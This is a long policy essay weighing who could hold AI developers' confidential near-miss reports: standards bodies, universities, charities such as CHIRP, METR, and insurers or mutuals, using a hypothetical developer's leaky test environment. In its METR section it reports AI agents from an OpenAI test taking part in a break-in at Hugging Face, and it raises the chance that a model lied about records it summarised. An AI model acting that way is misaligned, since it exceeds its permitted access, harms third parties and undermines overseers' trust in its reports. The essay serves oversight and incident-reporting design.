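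A developer harmed by a SAFE finding might never see the reports the reviewers relied on, whereas Hydrolevel's customers could at least read the official letter, and Hydrolevel eventually found out who was behind it. SAFE would need to record every reviewer's commercial interests and let someone outside the membership examine the original evidence after a complaint.

### When a standard fails

The organisation that wrote a rule is badly placed to judge whether the rule caused a failure. Suppose Alder had followed a published standard that required developers to check a test environment for outside connections during setup, and the vendor opened the connection two days later. The near miss would show that one check is not enough. But the committee members who had agreed on one check, perhaps after months of argument over the cost, might prefer to conclude that Alder had applied the standard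 badly.

Consensus makes this worse, because if Alder and its vendor both sit on the committee, they could object to a blunt account of the failure until the wording became harmless. Consensus suits a specification, since companies are more likely to follow a rule they have accepted, but SAFE's reviewers should be able to publish a finding over the objections of the companies involved.

A standards body that also certifies companies faces a different problem. If Alder's customers require a certificate, and the certifier holds Alder's confidential report, the certifier has to choose between ignoring what it knows and withdrawing the certificate. Withdrawal could cost Alder more than many fines. ISO avoids the conflict by writing standards and leaving certification to other organisations.

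The Linux Foundation already has interests in this area. In June 2026 it announced the Appia Foundation, which writes specifications for checking and auditing AI systems and whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2026). Appia and SAFE are separate projects, and Appia could use SAFE's lessons, but they would share a host that some of Appia's members help to fund. At a minimum, nobody who works on an Appia assessment should be able to open a SAFE report.

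The developers' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have a worse conflict of the same kind, because it would both write the reporting rules and accredit the auditors. Li reports that by late September the working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models. A sceptical person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution mainly to answer public concern.

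The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents and often finds fault with rules written by the FAA, but until 1975 both agencies belonged to the Transportation Department. Congress made the board fully independent because its investigations could require it to criticise other agencies. The same reasoning favours letting SAFE send recommendations to a standards committee that has no access to the underlying reports. The committee would know less about each case, but it could ask SAFE's analysts to explain.

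UL, the American product-safety organisation that began by testing electrical equipment for fire insurers in the 1890s, has divided its work in a similar way. One non-profit does research, another writes standards, and a company, UL Solutions, tests and certifies products for paying customers. The research arm has supported the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events run by a separate non-profit, and has gained experience in sorting AI failures into useful types. But the database relies largely on news coverage and usually names the companies involved, so it is little evidence that developers would trust UL with confidential reports. The standards arm has also held a controlling stake in UL Solutions, so the three parts are less financially separate than they appear.

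### Open habits and confidential reports

Open-source projects normally work in public. SAFE's drafters invited comments on GitHub, where anyone can see who proposed a change and why. This works well for writing a reporting form or a test, because outsiders can find mistakes and notice when a company weakens a rule. Openness also offers some legal protection, because competitors who meet under published rules and keep minutes are less likely to be accused of collusion than those who meet privately. SAFE would lose part of that protection whenever its reviewers met privately to discuss Alder.

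Open-source developers keep some secrets. When someone finds a serious flaw in Linux, the people who maintain its different versions prepare a fix in private before announcing the flaw. The mailing list they use for this has long limited secrecy to 14 days. Akrites, a project that began in June, has a shared response team and a process that the Linux Foundation (2026) described at the launch as "built on confidentiality-first principles".

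These arrangements keep a flaw secret only until users can install the fix. After that, everyone benefits from knowing about it, and a flaw in shared software seldom embarrasses one company alone. But Alder's identity could remain sensitive for years after it closed the connection. A well-meaning volunteer who is used to publishing everything when the fix is ready might release the detail that identifies Alder.

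SAFE would keep the first report confidential and publish de-identified lessons. The public report due after 30 days is harder to reconcile with that confidentiality. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the member would publish it, subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". This seems reasonable for an incident that has harmed outsiders, since the victims already know and the public has a claim to an explanation. But it would discourage reporting of near misses, because Alder would be announcing a mistake that nobody else had noticed. The drafters could solve this by exempting near misses from public reports.

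They could also limit the Linux Foundation to the work that benefits from openness, which is publishing the reporting form, the tests and the recommended controls. A separate custodian with paid, vetted staff would receive the reports. Other standards bodies may already be moving towards a common reporting form. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has written a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and ISO and the European standards body ETSI are considering whether to build on it, according to *When it comes to AI incidents*. The article also says the framework lacks information that security teams need, which SAFE's drafters could supply. A common form would let any custodian combine reports from different countries and companies, but the custodian would still need to be housed outside the companies that sell the remedies.

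## The case for an academic consortium or a new charity

Universities and charities sell neither AI models nor the tools for securing them, and they can't fine anyone. A group of universities could jointly run a steward, or donors could found a charity solely to hold near-miss reports and publish the lessons. Either body would answer to its own trustees instead of to developers or a regulator.

Researchers suggested something like this years before the breaches of 2026. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues include two similar proposals in their collection of early writing on AI incident reporting. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues proposed "a trusted neutral third party" that would gather companies' private information under non-disclosure agreements and anonymise it. A different organisation could run the resulting database. In 2023, Shrishak proposed that a third party, not a regulator,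 keep a database of near misses. The third party would give each reporter a proof of submission before removing identifying details from the report, and the reporter could use the proof to claim limited immunity from fines. But Shrishak doubted that a privately run database could attract many reports without a regulator's support.

### The Disclosure Coordination Center

The most detailed academic proposal is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper in which 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy called for an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. The paper is about flaws that outsiders find in general-purpose AI. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel explain that many researchers who find a flaw never report it, partly because they lack legal protection.

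Under the proposal, independent researchers, security testers and users would fill in a standard report describing the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. The centre would send the report to everyone who might need to act, including data providers, developers and the sites that host models. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed their rules.

Who would run the centre is still undecided. Universities would be natural hosts, since Longpre works at MIT and Appel at Stanford, and Carnegie Mellon has coordinated reports of software flaws for decades. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous, and four did not coordinate with other organisations. The team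 then built a reporting site, also called FLARE-AI, instead of founding an institution. Carnegie Mellon helped launch the site, which can handle much of the routing that a centre would do.

A steward for developers' own near misses would need different disclosure rules and different legal protection. An outsider who finds a flaw usually wants the developer to fix it and is often happy for the public to hear about it. Nine of the 12 systems in the survey allow public disclosure. Alder would want its reports kept confidential. The legal protection shields researchers from developers, but Alder needs protection from rivals, prosecutors and plaintiffs.

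Alder could probably describe its open connection on FLARE-AI's form, which accepts hazards as well as incidents. But the site is for reporting flaws in deployed systems, and Alder had not released its model. If the centre treated Alder's report like any other and sent it to every affected party, Alder's competitors would receive it.

The centre could run a second, closed channel for developers. Its staff would then sometimes hear about the same fault from both outside researchers and the developer. No other candidate could offer this to the same extent. If outside researchers reported a weakness that a developer had left out of its own account, an analyst could ask the developer about it. But the centre would have to keep the two sets of files apart, or an outsider's public report could reveal the source of a confidential one.

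### Publishing, hiring and company money

Academics get jobs and grants by publishing. An analyst who spent three years on reports like Alder's might have little to show a hiring committee. The most striking cases would be the most publishable, but they are also the easiest to trace. Journals and other researchers would want to see the evidence. Some universities also restrict secret work on principle. Stanford, for example, bars research programmes that require secrecy, with limited exceptions.

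Universities have got around this by doing sensitive work in separate institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Both are federally funded research centres, so a university steward that followed their example could end up with a government sponsor and the problems that come with one.

Staff turnover would be a problem even without a conflict over publishing. Doctoral students leave after about five years and postdoctoral researchers often after two or three. In AI, many of them go to the companies whose reports they would have been reading. A non-disclosure agreement can stop a former analyst from taking Alder's file to a competitor, but the analyst will still remember which test environment failed. Permanent staff would help, if the university could afford them. Barnes, who founded the non-profit evaluator METR, has written that it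 competes directly with AI companies for researchers and that the companies' soaring pay limits its hiring. Few universities could match even METR's salaries.

AI companies also fund a lot of academic research and give researchers computing power and access to models. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined AI faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Even an analyst who accepted none of this support might work for a university that was asking one of the developers to pay for a new building.

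A consortium would dilute any one company's influence, but it would also have more ties to declare. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's new reporting system needs strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. A university steward would need such standards at least as much, and they would have to cover the university's finances as well as the analyst's.

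### The Boston College tapes

Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College's Belfast Project recorded interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. The journalist Ed Moloney directed the project, and Anthony McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed the republicans. Interviewees talked about serious crimes because the project had promised to keep each interview closed until the speaker died or agreed to its release. Moloney's contract with the college limited this promise to what American law allowed, but the form that interviewees signed did not mention that limit.

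In 2011 police in Northern Ireland were investigating the murder of Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten whom the IRA had abducted in 1972. Britain asked for help under a legal-assistance treaty, and the US Justice Department subpoenaed the college. The college gave up the interviews of one man who had already died and contested the demand for others. A federal judge reviewed the material privately and ordered the college to hand over much of it. A federal appeals court rejected a separate challenge by Moloney and McIntyre in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their case. In 2013 the appeals court cut one of the orders from 85 interviews to 11, because the rest had too little to do with the murder.

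The police got the tapes, and the college later offered to return interviews to the people who had given them. A prosecution that relied on the tapes failed in 2019, when the judge ruled them unreliable and kept them out of evidence. By then, interviewees had spent years fearing arrest or reprisals.

A university's promise of confidentiality does not bind a court. A demand that began with a foreign police force defeated the college's promise, and no one at the college had to act in bad faith for that to happen. A steward in Massachusetts could likewise face a request from European investigators.

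Alder's open connection is less serious than a murder, and courts have protected academics in less serious cases. In 1998 the same appeals court refused to make two business professors, Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard, give Microsoft their confidential interviews with employees of its rival Netscape. Microsoft wanted them for its defence in the government's antitrust case. The court weighed Microsoft's need for the interviews against the damage to research, and noted that Microsoft could question Netscape's employees itself.

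A university could therefore tell Alder's engineer that it would have a reasonable chance of resisting a competitor's demand for disclosure and a poor chance of resisting one from a criminal investigation. It could not promise the outcome in either case, because a judge would decide after the engineer had talked. US federal law gives hospitals a privilege when they report to patient safety organisations, but AI developers have nothing similar. An honest consent form would have to explain this, and some engineers would then say less.

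A steward can at least keep less identifying information than Boston College, which kept names and voices because historians need to know who is speaking. Someone studying test environments could discard the engineer's name once they had no more questions for the engineer.

### Britain's CHIRP

A British charity, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), already collects confidential incident reports from pilots and sailors. It began in 1982 as a joint project of the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British aviation, and a Royal Air Force medical institute. CHIRP based its methods on NASA's reporting system. By November 1989, flight crews had sent it 1,139 reports, according to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament. It became a charitable trust in 1996, according to Aerossurance's *CHIRP*, and added a maritime programme in 2003.

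When a report arrives, CHIRP's staff discuss it with the reporter and check the details. They normally turn away anonymous reports. If the reporter consents, they raise the concern with a regulator, a company or another body that can act, without identifying the reporter. They then tell the reporter what happened and may publish the case in a newsletter. After closing the case, they delete the reporter's personal details, so even CHIRP can no longer contact that person, according to CHIRP's *What we do*.

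CHIRP also grades aviation reports by their value for safety. Its *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024) counts 35 of the year's 489 reports as high value, meaning that staff should take each one up with safety agencies as a priority. They still need the reporter's consent to do so. If the reporter refuses, CHIRP may know of a danger that it cannot raise with those agencies, although the law separately requires people to report accidents and certain other events to the authorities.

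That rule would be too weak for frontier AI. If another developer was about to use Alder's vendor, the steward could not wait for Alder's lawyers to decide whether to allow a warning. The steward would have to require consent to urgent warnings before accepting the report.

CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) records 477 aviation reports and 300 from individual seafarers, and companies shared another 980 of their own maritime reports. Staff raised 142 reports with regulators, companies and flag states (the countries where ships are registered). CHIRP cannot order anyone to act and has no official connection with any flag state. But it approached 15 of them that year about safety concerns and, by its own account, got action in all but two cases. A charity can evidently have influence without legal power, at least when its evidence is good and the remedy is fairly cheap.

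The number of aviation reports has fallen, however. CHIRP accepted an average of 797 a year between 2014 and 2019. Reports from flight crews dropped from 98 to 52 in the latest year, and the charity did not know whether to be worried or reassured. Fewer reports could mean that airlines are handling concerns better, or that pilots no longer bother to report them.

CHIRP is also closer to its regulator than its charitable status suggests. The CAA has funded the aviation programme since it began and is now its only funder. CHIRP says that donors take no part in its strategic or operational decisions. But its trustees set the strategy, and one of them, Glenn Bradley, was nominated by the CAA and is its head of flight operations. As a trustee, Bradley must by law act in the charity's interests. The CAA has no access to CHIRP's database, and the CAA's *Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting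 Programme (CHIRP)* (2024) stresses that the programme's staff and premises are separate from the CAA's own.

For pilots and cabin crew this arrangement works well enough, because the person who reports is not the company that might get into trouble. CHIRP regularly sends the CAA anonymised intelligence about organisations that the regulator is reviewing. The CAA's flight operations staff have used it to focus their oversight, and some companies changed their policies as a result, which a tired pilot would welcome.

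An AI charity that copied CHIRP exactly would protect the engineer who reported the open connection, but it could still help a regulator decide to look more closely at Alder. That might be the right design for a channel that takes reports from employees. A charity that wanted developers to report on themselves would also have to protect the company's identity, and CHIRP has little experience of doing that.

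### METR's terms with OpenAI

METR, a non-profit, has shown how a charity might work with a frontier developer it has no power over. On 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in, METR and OpenAI agreed on an outside investigation.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, all about the models and how they had behaved. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded everything else, including the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry and its planned repairs. METR therefore did not ask why the staff on call had let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, although other developers might learn more from that decision than from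 anything the agents did.

Within these limits, OpenAI was generous. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time with much fuller data after they had pointed out gaps. They worked with about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs access to every model involved and the ability to search its training data.

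METR could publish an outline of the work's scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public, and it limited how many passages of the agents' reasoning METR could quote directly. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. METR kept the right to tell readers if it thought OpenAI had removed something important without an agreed description. METR states at the start of its report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

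METR acknowledged in a footnote that it depends on good relations with companies. Its staff had worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and redacted the text. They stood by their conclusions, and the admission makes the report easier to trust. But METR was writing about only one developer, and a steward would face this pressure from six developers.

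METR could not compel OpenAI to show it anything, either. On the day the reports came out, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some matters. A charity that holds near-miss reports would see even less than METR did if a developer chose not to send one.

The investigation also relied on OpenAI's technology. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly to read records that were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of this reading, was one of the models that had taken part in the break-in. METR found no sign that the model had lied about what it read, but could not rule it out. A steward could avoid this by using another developer's model, but that would send Alder's files to a competitor's computers, so the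 steward would probably have to run an open model on its own machines.

METR has shown that a small non-profit can work with several rival developers at once. It has tested ways of assessing risk with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only certain employees may see. A steward could adopt a similar system and assign different analysts to different developers, although someone would still have to compare reports from different developers.

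### Donors with ties to developers

METR is funded by donations. Its supporters include several American foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the Audacious Project, which pools large gifts. It does not accept money from AI companies, or donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. METR used to be less strict about employees. In the earlier post about recruitment, Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from them if they were not senior decision-makers and their money made up less than half of its funding.

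A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. If METR became a steward, Alder would want to know whether the people advising that regulator could read Alder's report, and METR might have to choose between the two jobs.

A charity that bans donations from AI companies' employees could still take money from the companies' investors. Jane Street bought shares in Anthropic in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. METR also receives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Neither fact is evidence that METR has favoured Anthropic. But if a charity with the same supporters published a mild notice about a fault at Anthropic, OpenAI might wonder whether those supporters had influenced it.

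The largest funder of work on AI safety has similar connections. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and has reportedly moved the stake into a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former leader of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a small non-profit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

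These connections exist largely because a small group of people took an interest in AI safety before most others did. They founded the companies, invested in them and paid for the research. A new charity could look for donors elsewhere, but foundations with no connection to AI may not see why they should pay to protect the secrets of very rich companies.

Donors' opinions could cause as much trouble as their investments. Many people who give money to reduce the risks of AI also want stricter laws or slower development. Even if the charity never campaigned for either, a developer might suspect that the reports it submitted would be used as evidence in someone else's campaign. The charity's founding document could forbid lobbying, and its board could include people with no position on AI policy, but these measures would make the charity less attractive to some donors.

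A hidden connection to a developer can damage an institution, as Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, has learned. In late 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models, and had access to most of them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier, and acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. A steward has to keep many secrets for developers, but it should make public the terms on which it works for them.

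### Starting a charity and keeping it open

CHIRP spent only about £538,000 on its two programmes in 2024/25. The year before, its aviation programme had the equivalent of 2.2 full-time staff, plus contractors and volunteers. Nearly 200 unpaid experts sit on its advisory boards and review reports after staff have removed the identifying details.

An AI charity could not copy this cheaply. The free computing that METR used in six days was worth more than half of CHIRP's annual spending. Before it received its first report, the charity would need analysts who could otherwise work for developers, lawyers who could fight a subpoena, and defences against foreign spies. It would also struggle to use volunteers, because most people with the expertise to review Alder's report are current or former employees of Alder's few competitors.

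Small organisations also have ordinary operational failures. A licensing problem at CHIRP's computer contractor once stopped new reporters from using its website, and the charity had to direct them to other ways of reporting. That was an embarrassment in aviation, but an AI developer trying to warn others about an agent loose on the internet would need a channel that worked at any hour.

The aviation programme depends entirely on the CAA's grant. CHIRP ended the year with about £185,000 in hand, enough to run the whole charity for roughly four months, and its grant terms forbid moving money between the aviation and maritime programmes. The maritime programme has more funders. CHIRP's report lists five maritime grants of between £21,000 and £65,000, so losing one would strain the programme but not necessarily close it. But a charity with five donors has to keep applying for money, and CHIRP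 lists failure to replace an expiring grant among its main risks.

AI non-profits can raise far larger sums, often from a single funder. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, on top of about $12 million from the same funder since March 2025. A grant of that size could launch a steward almost at once, whereas Congress might take years. But the steward would then depend on one funder that few others could replace.

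If that supporter left, the charity would have to decide what to do with its files. CHIRP deletes personal details, so closing would be fairly simple because a successor would receive only stripped reports. An AI steward's technical records could still identify Alder after the engineer's name was removed. Charity law generally requires a closing charity to pass its remaining assets to another with similar purposes. Like a research centre that might change sponsors, the charity would therefore need to promise to return or destroy identifiable records. It would also need to set aside enough money to pay staff to do this.

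## The case for an insurer or an industry mutual

An insurer would be funded by premiums rather than donations. It loses money when the companies it covers have accidents, so it has a financial reason to find out why accidents happen. A charity can only ask Alder to report near misses, but an insurer could give Alder a discount for reporting them, or make reporting a condition of the policy and refuse to pay if Alder didn't report.

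Insurers have improved safety in other industries. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that property insurers paid for electrical equipment standards, and that car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Trout also explains that an insurer may invest more in safety than its customers would, because it benefits from protecting all of them. A homeowner who fireproofs one house gains nothing from making the neighbours safer, but a company that insures the whole street can save money on every house. If one insurer covered all six frontier developers, a warning about Alder's vendor could save it from paying another developer's claim.

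Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, were more pessimistic, doubting that insurers would price policies in ways that made AI safer. Trout agrees with them that insurance would need help from public policy, such as clearer rules on who is liable.

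### Commercial insurers, pools and mutuals

A commercial insurer sells policies for its shareholders' profit. In a pool, several insurers share a risk that none of them would take alone, and a joint staff usually handles the policies. American insurers formed three pools for nuclear plants in 1956, according to a State of Connecticut examination of American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that now covers the plants' liability to the public. A mutual belongs to the companies it insures, which choose its directors, share any surplus and may have to make up a shortfall.

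These differences affect who might read Alder's report. A commercial insurer might also cover the businesses that Alder's agents could harm. An insurer that pays a hospital for damage can usually sue whoever caused it, and Alder's reports would be useful evidence if Alder was not also its customer. A pool's joint staff could keep the reports from the member insurers, but those insurers would still be paying for the cover and could reasonably ask what it included. In a mutual, Alder's competitors would be on the board, as they are at the Frontier Model Forum.

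### AI insurance in 2026

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. Fourteen of the 26 explicitly offered AI cover. Munich Re has insured businesses against declining model performance since 2018. Armilla, which sells through the Lloyd's of London market, covers losses from false output, and Coalition covers the response to deepfakes. The study relied on public materials, so it shows what insurers advertise, not which claims they would pay.

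These products are mostly for businesses that use AI, and their limits are low by a frontier developer's standards. AIUC, for example, has advertised up to $50 million of cover for losses caused by AI agents.

Many other insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has written clauses that exclude losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley has filed a broad exclusion. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also sought regulators' permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to exclude them. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of such requests, according to reporting by The Information cited in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026).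 Most policies still do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

No frontier developer appears to have bought cover for a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

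Insurers are especially worried about one fault causing many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by Leung and colleagues, called this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". A steward's reports could help by revealing a shared fault before it causes losses. But an insurer that has excluded AI losses has little reason to pay for the analysis, and no policy that would let it demand Alder's reports.

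The richest developers may not need an outside insurer's policy. Trout expects major AI companies that can't find cover to insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A captive could not be a steward of near-miss reports, because each developer would be reporting to itself.

### The nuclear utilities' mutual

American utilities had trouble insuring nuclear plants too, and dealt with part of the problem by insuring one another. They set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. NEIL covers damage to the plants themselves, and by 2020 it insured essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to the rating agency AM Best.

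NEIL links premiums to safety by considering each plant's rating from INPO, the industry's safety body. It also gives each utility a financial interest in the others' plants. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, set a premium of $4,785,000 for the year. It also allowed NEIL to charge the plant's owners a further $47,850,000, which they could have owed because of an accident in another state.

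Nuclear insurers also priced a rare disaster with very little data. Trout reports that by the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

NEIL is a limited precedent for a steward of near-miss reports. INPO, rather than NEIL, collects and studies the nuclear industry's reports, though NEIL uses INPO's ratings. NEIL's customers also cannot easily leave. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, began requiring at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, and for years only NEIL provided it. Frontier AI developers seem to face no comparable requirement.

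*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) nevertheless proposes a similar mutual for frontier AI, with NEIL as one of its models. If all six developers shared losses equally, a $3 billion accident at one of them would cost each $500 million, giving each good reason to care about its rivals' test environments. But the fault at Irregular, a vendor, affected four developers. If it had cost each of them $3 billion, all six members would have owed $2 billion each towards the $12 billion total. The four would have recovered a net third of their losses, and the other two would have paid $2 billion each for a fault that didn't affect them.

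### The repository that insurers helped to design

Insurers have already helped design a confidential reporting system. From 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) brought them together with companies' security chiefs and other specialists to discuss cyber insurance, and in February 2015 it set up a working group on a shared repository of cyber incidents. The group published three papers that year, on the repository's benefits, the 16 categories of data it should hold, and the obstacles to sharing. The paper on data includes a worked example of a near miss, titled "Disaster Averted".

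The third paper, DHS's *Overcoming Perceived Obstacles to Sharing into a Cyber Incident Data Repository* (2015), outlined a way to protect contributors. Each report would carry a random identifier in place of the company's name. An administrator would transfer it by hand from the server where it arrived to a second one, so that someone who broke into the second would have trouble tracing the source. The administrator would also keep the key to the identifiers separately, check that contributors were genuine, and destroy the original records if the rules or the contributor required it.

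The working group recognised that stronger anonymity would make reports harder to verify. It also worried that the pooled data could raise premiums for a whole industry, or make the most common incidents "uninsurable or prohibitively expensive to insure". Removing Alder's name would not prevent this, because there are only six developers and an insurer that learned that test environments often leak could charge them all more.

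Nobody built the repository, and there seems to be no official explanation. One likely reason is that no organisation took it on. DHS had decided that federal agencies would not build or run it and hoped that a private organisation would. The working group also wanted a safe-harbour law to protect contributors from subpoenas and liability. The law Congress passed in December 2015 protected the sharing of technical signs of an attack, but it did not give full incident reports the protection the group wanted.

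CISA took over the project and was still considering whether existing repositories would be enough when it published *Cybersecurity Insurance*. It later announced that it planned to restart the working group with researchers at Stanford to study which security measures worked, using pooled, anonymous loss data. This was a more modest aim than collecting new reports from companies.

By then some insurers were already pooling data. In 2021 seven of them, including AIG, Chubb and Travelers, founded CyberAcuView, a company that combines and analyses members' data on cyber risks. This was easier than building the DHS repository because the insurers already had records of the claims they had paid. But like ORX's records of bank losses, claims data would leave out a near miss such as Alder's. Insurers may also not know much about the incidents they do pay for.

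### Why insurers receive so little in writing

Schwarcz and Wolff, the two sceptics about AI insurance, had studied this problem in cybersecurity with Daniel Woods. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) draws on 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how an attacker got in. The researchers took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent participants a summary to check.

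After a breach, a company often has a lawyer hire and direct the investigators, which improves the chances that legal privilege will keep the findings out of a later lawsuit. All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

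Insurers "virtually never" received anything in writing from the investigators. Lawyers usually briefed the insurers by phone. One broker said lawyers sometimes showed slides but would not let insurers keep copies or take photographs. The lawyers mainly feared that sharing documents could forfeit privilege, but some also worried that an insurer would use the documents to refuse a claim or raise the premium.

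The lawyers controlled these investigations, but insurers helped create the arrangement. Many insurers refer customers to approved law firms, and the lawyers who got much of their work this way were particularly likely to prevent a written report. Insurers accepted knowing so little partly because they also pay for lawsuits after a breach, so a damaging report could cost them money. Some also feared losing customers if they demanded more information.

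An insurer wants accurate data, but it may want even more to keep that data away from a plaintiff. This is a serious problem for the argument that relies on an insurer's interest in accuracy. One insurer told researchers that most insurers do not know how to read a forensic report or how to react to it.

Interviews can't establish how common these practices are, and the researchers recruited many of the lawyers through insurers' approved lists. Some insurers had also begun to resist these practices. One had drafted a policy requiring customers to hand over all investigators' reports, and a foreign insurer had refused to pay a claim until it saw one.

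### Alder's premium

Suppose Alder pays $10 million a year for $100 million of cover and its insurer asks for near-miss reports. If Alder reports the open connection, there is a one-in-four chance that the insurer will raise the premium by 20% for three years. The expected cost of reporting is 0.25 × $2 million × 3, or $1.5 million.

The insurer could also use the report to dispute a later claim. When Alder applied for the policy, it stated that its test environments had no outside connections, and the report could be evidence that this was false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one of Alder's agents will cause a $100 million loss during those three years. If the report makes the insurer 20 percentage points more likely to refuse the claim successfully, the expected cost to Alder is 0.05 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $1 million.

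Reporting would therefore cost Alder about $2.5 million on average. A discount for joining the reporting scheme would not help much, because Alder could submit a few harmless reports, collect the discount and withhold this one.

The insurer could also make silence expensive. If the policy let it refuse any claim from a customer that had concealed a near miss, and it had an even chance of discovering the concealment after a loss, silence would have an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $2.5 million. That equals the cost of reporting, so a slightly better chance of discovery would make reporting cheaper. But the policy would also give Alder's lawyers a reason to tell the engineer not to write anything down, which would leave Alder with worse records and make discovery less likely. If the chance of discovery fell to one in ten, silence would cost only $500,000.

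Reporting could sometimes protect Alder. An insurer that renewed the policy after reading about the open connection would find it hard to argue later that Alder had hidden it. But Alder would first have to risk a higher premium.

### A firewall or a mutual

An insurer could promise that the staff who read near-miss reports would never share them with the staff who set premiums or handle claims. An outside auditor could check who had opened each file. If the insurer kept its promise, that would remove both costs in Alder's calculation.

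The firewall would also remove much of the reason for choosing an insurer. The argument was that an insurer could use reports to price risk and reward careful customers, but the firewall would prevent it from doing either with Alder's report. The insurer could still use the lessons to prevent losses, but an independent steward could provide those too.

A promise that protects only claims would probably not be enough. One insurer in the privilege study waited until it had paid a claim before asking the customer what had gone wrong, so that the customer would not fear being refused payment. Customers and their lawyers often still held back, and the insurer sometimes declined to renew their policies. Even a complete firewall might fail in a lawsuit over a claim, because either side could ask a court for the safety staff's files. American patient safety law avoids the problem by barring health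 insurers from holding hospitals' confidential reports.

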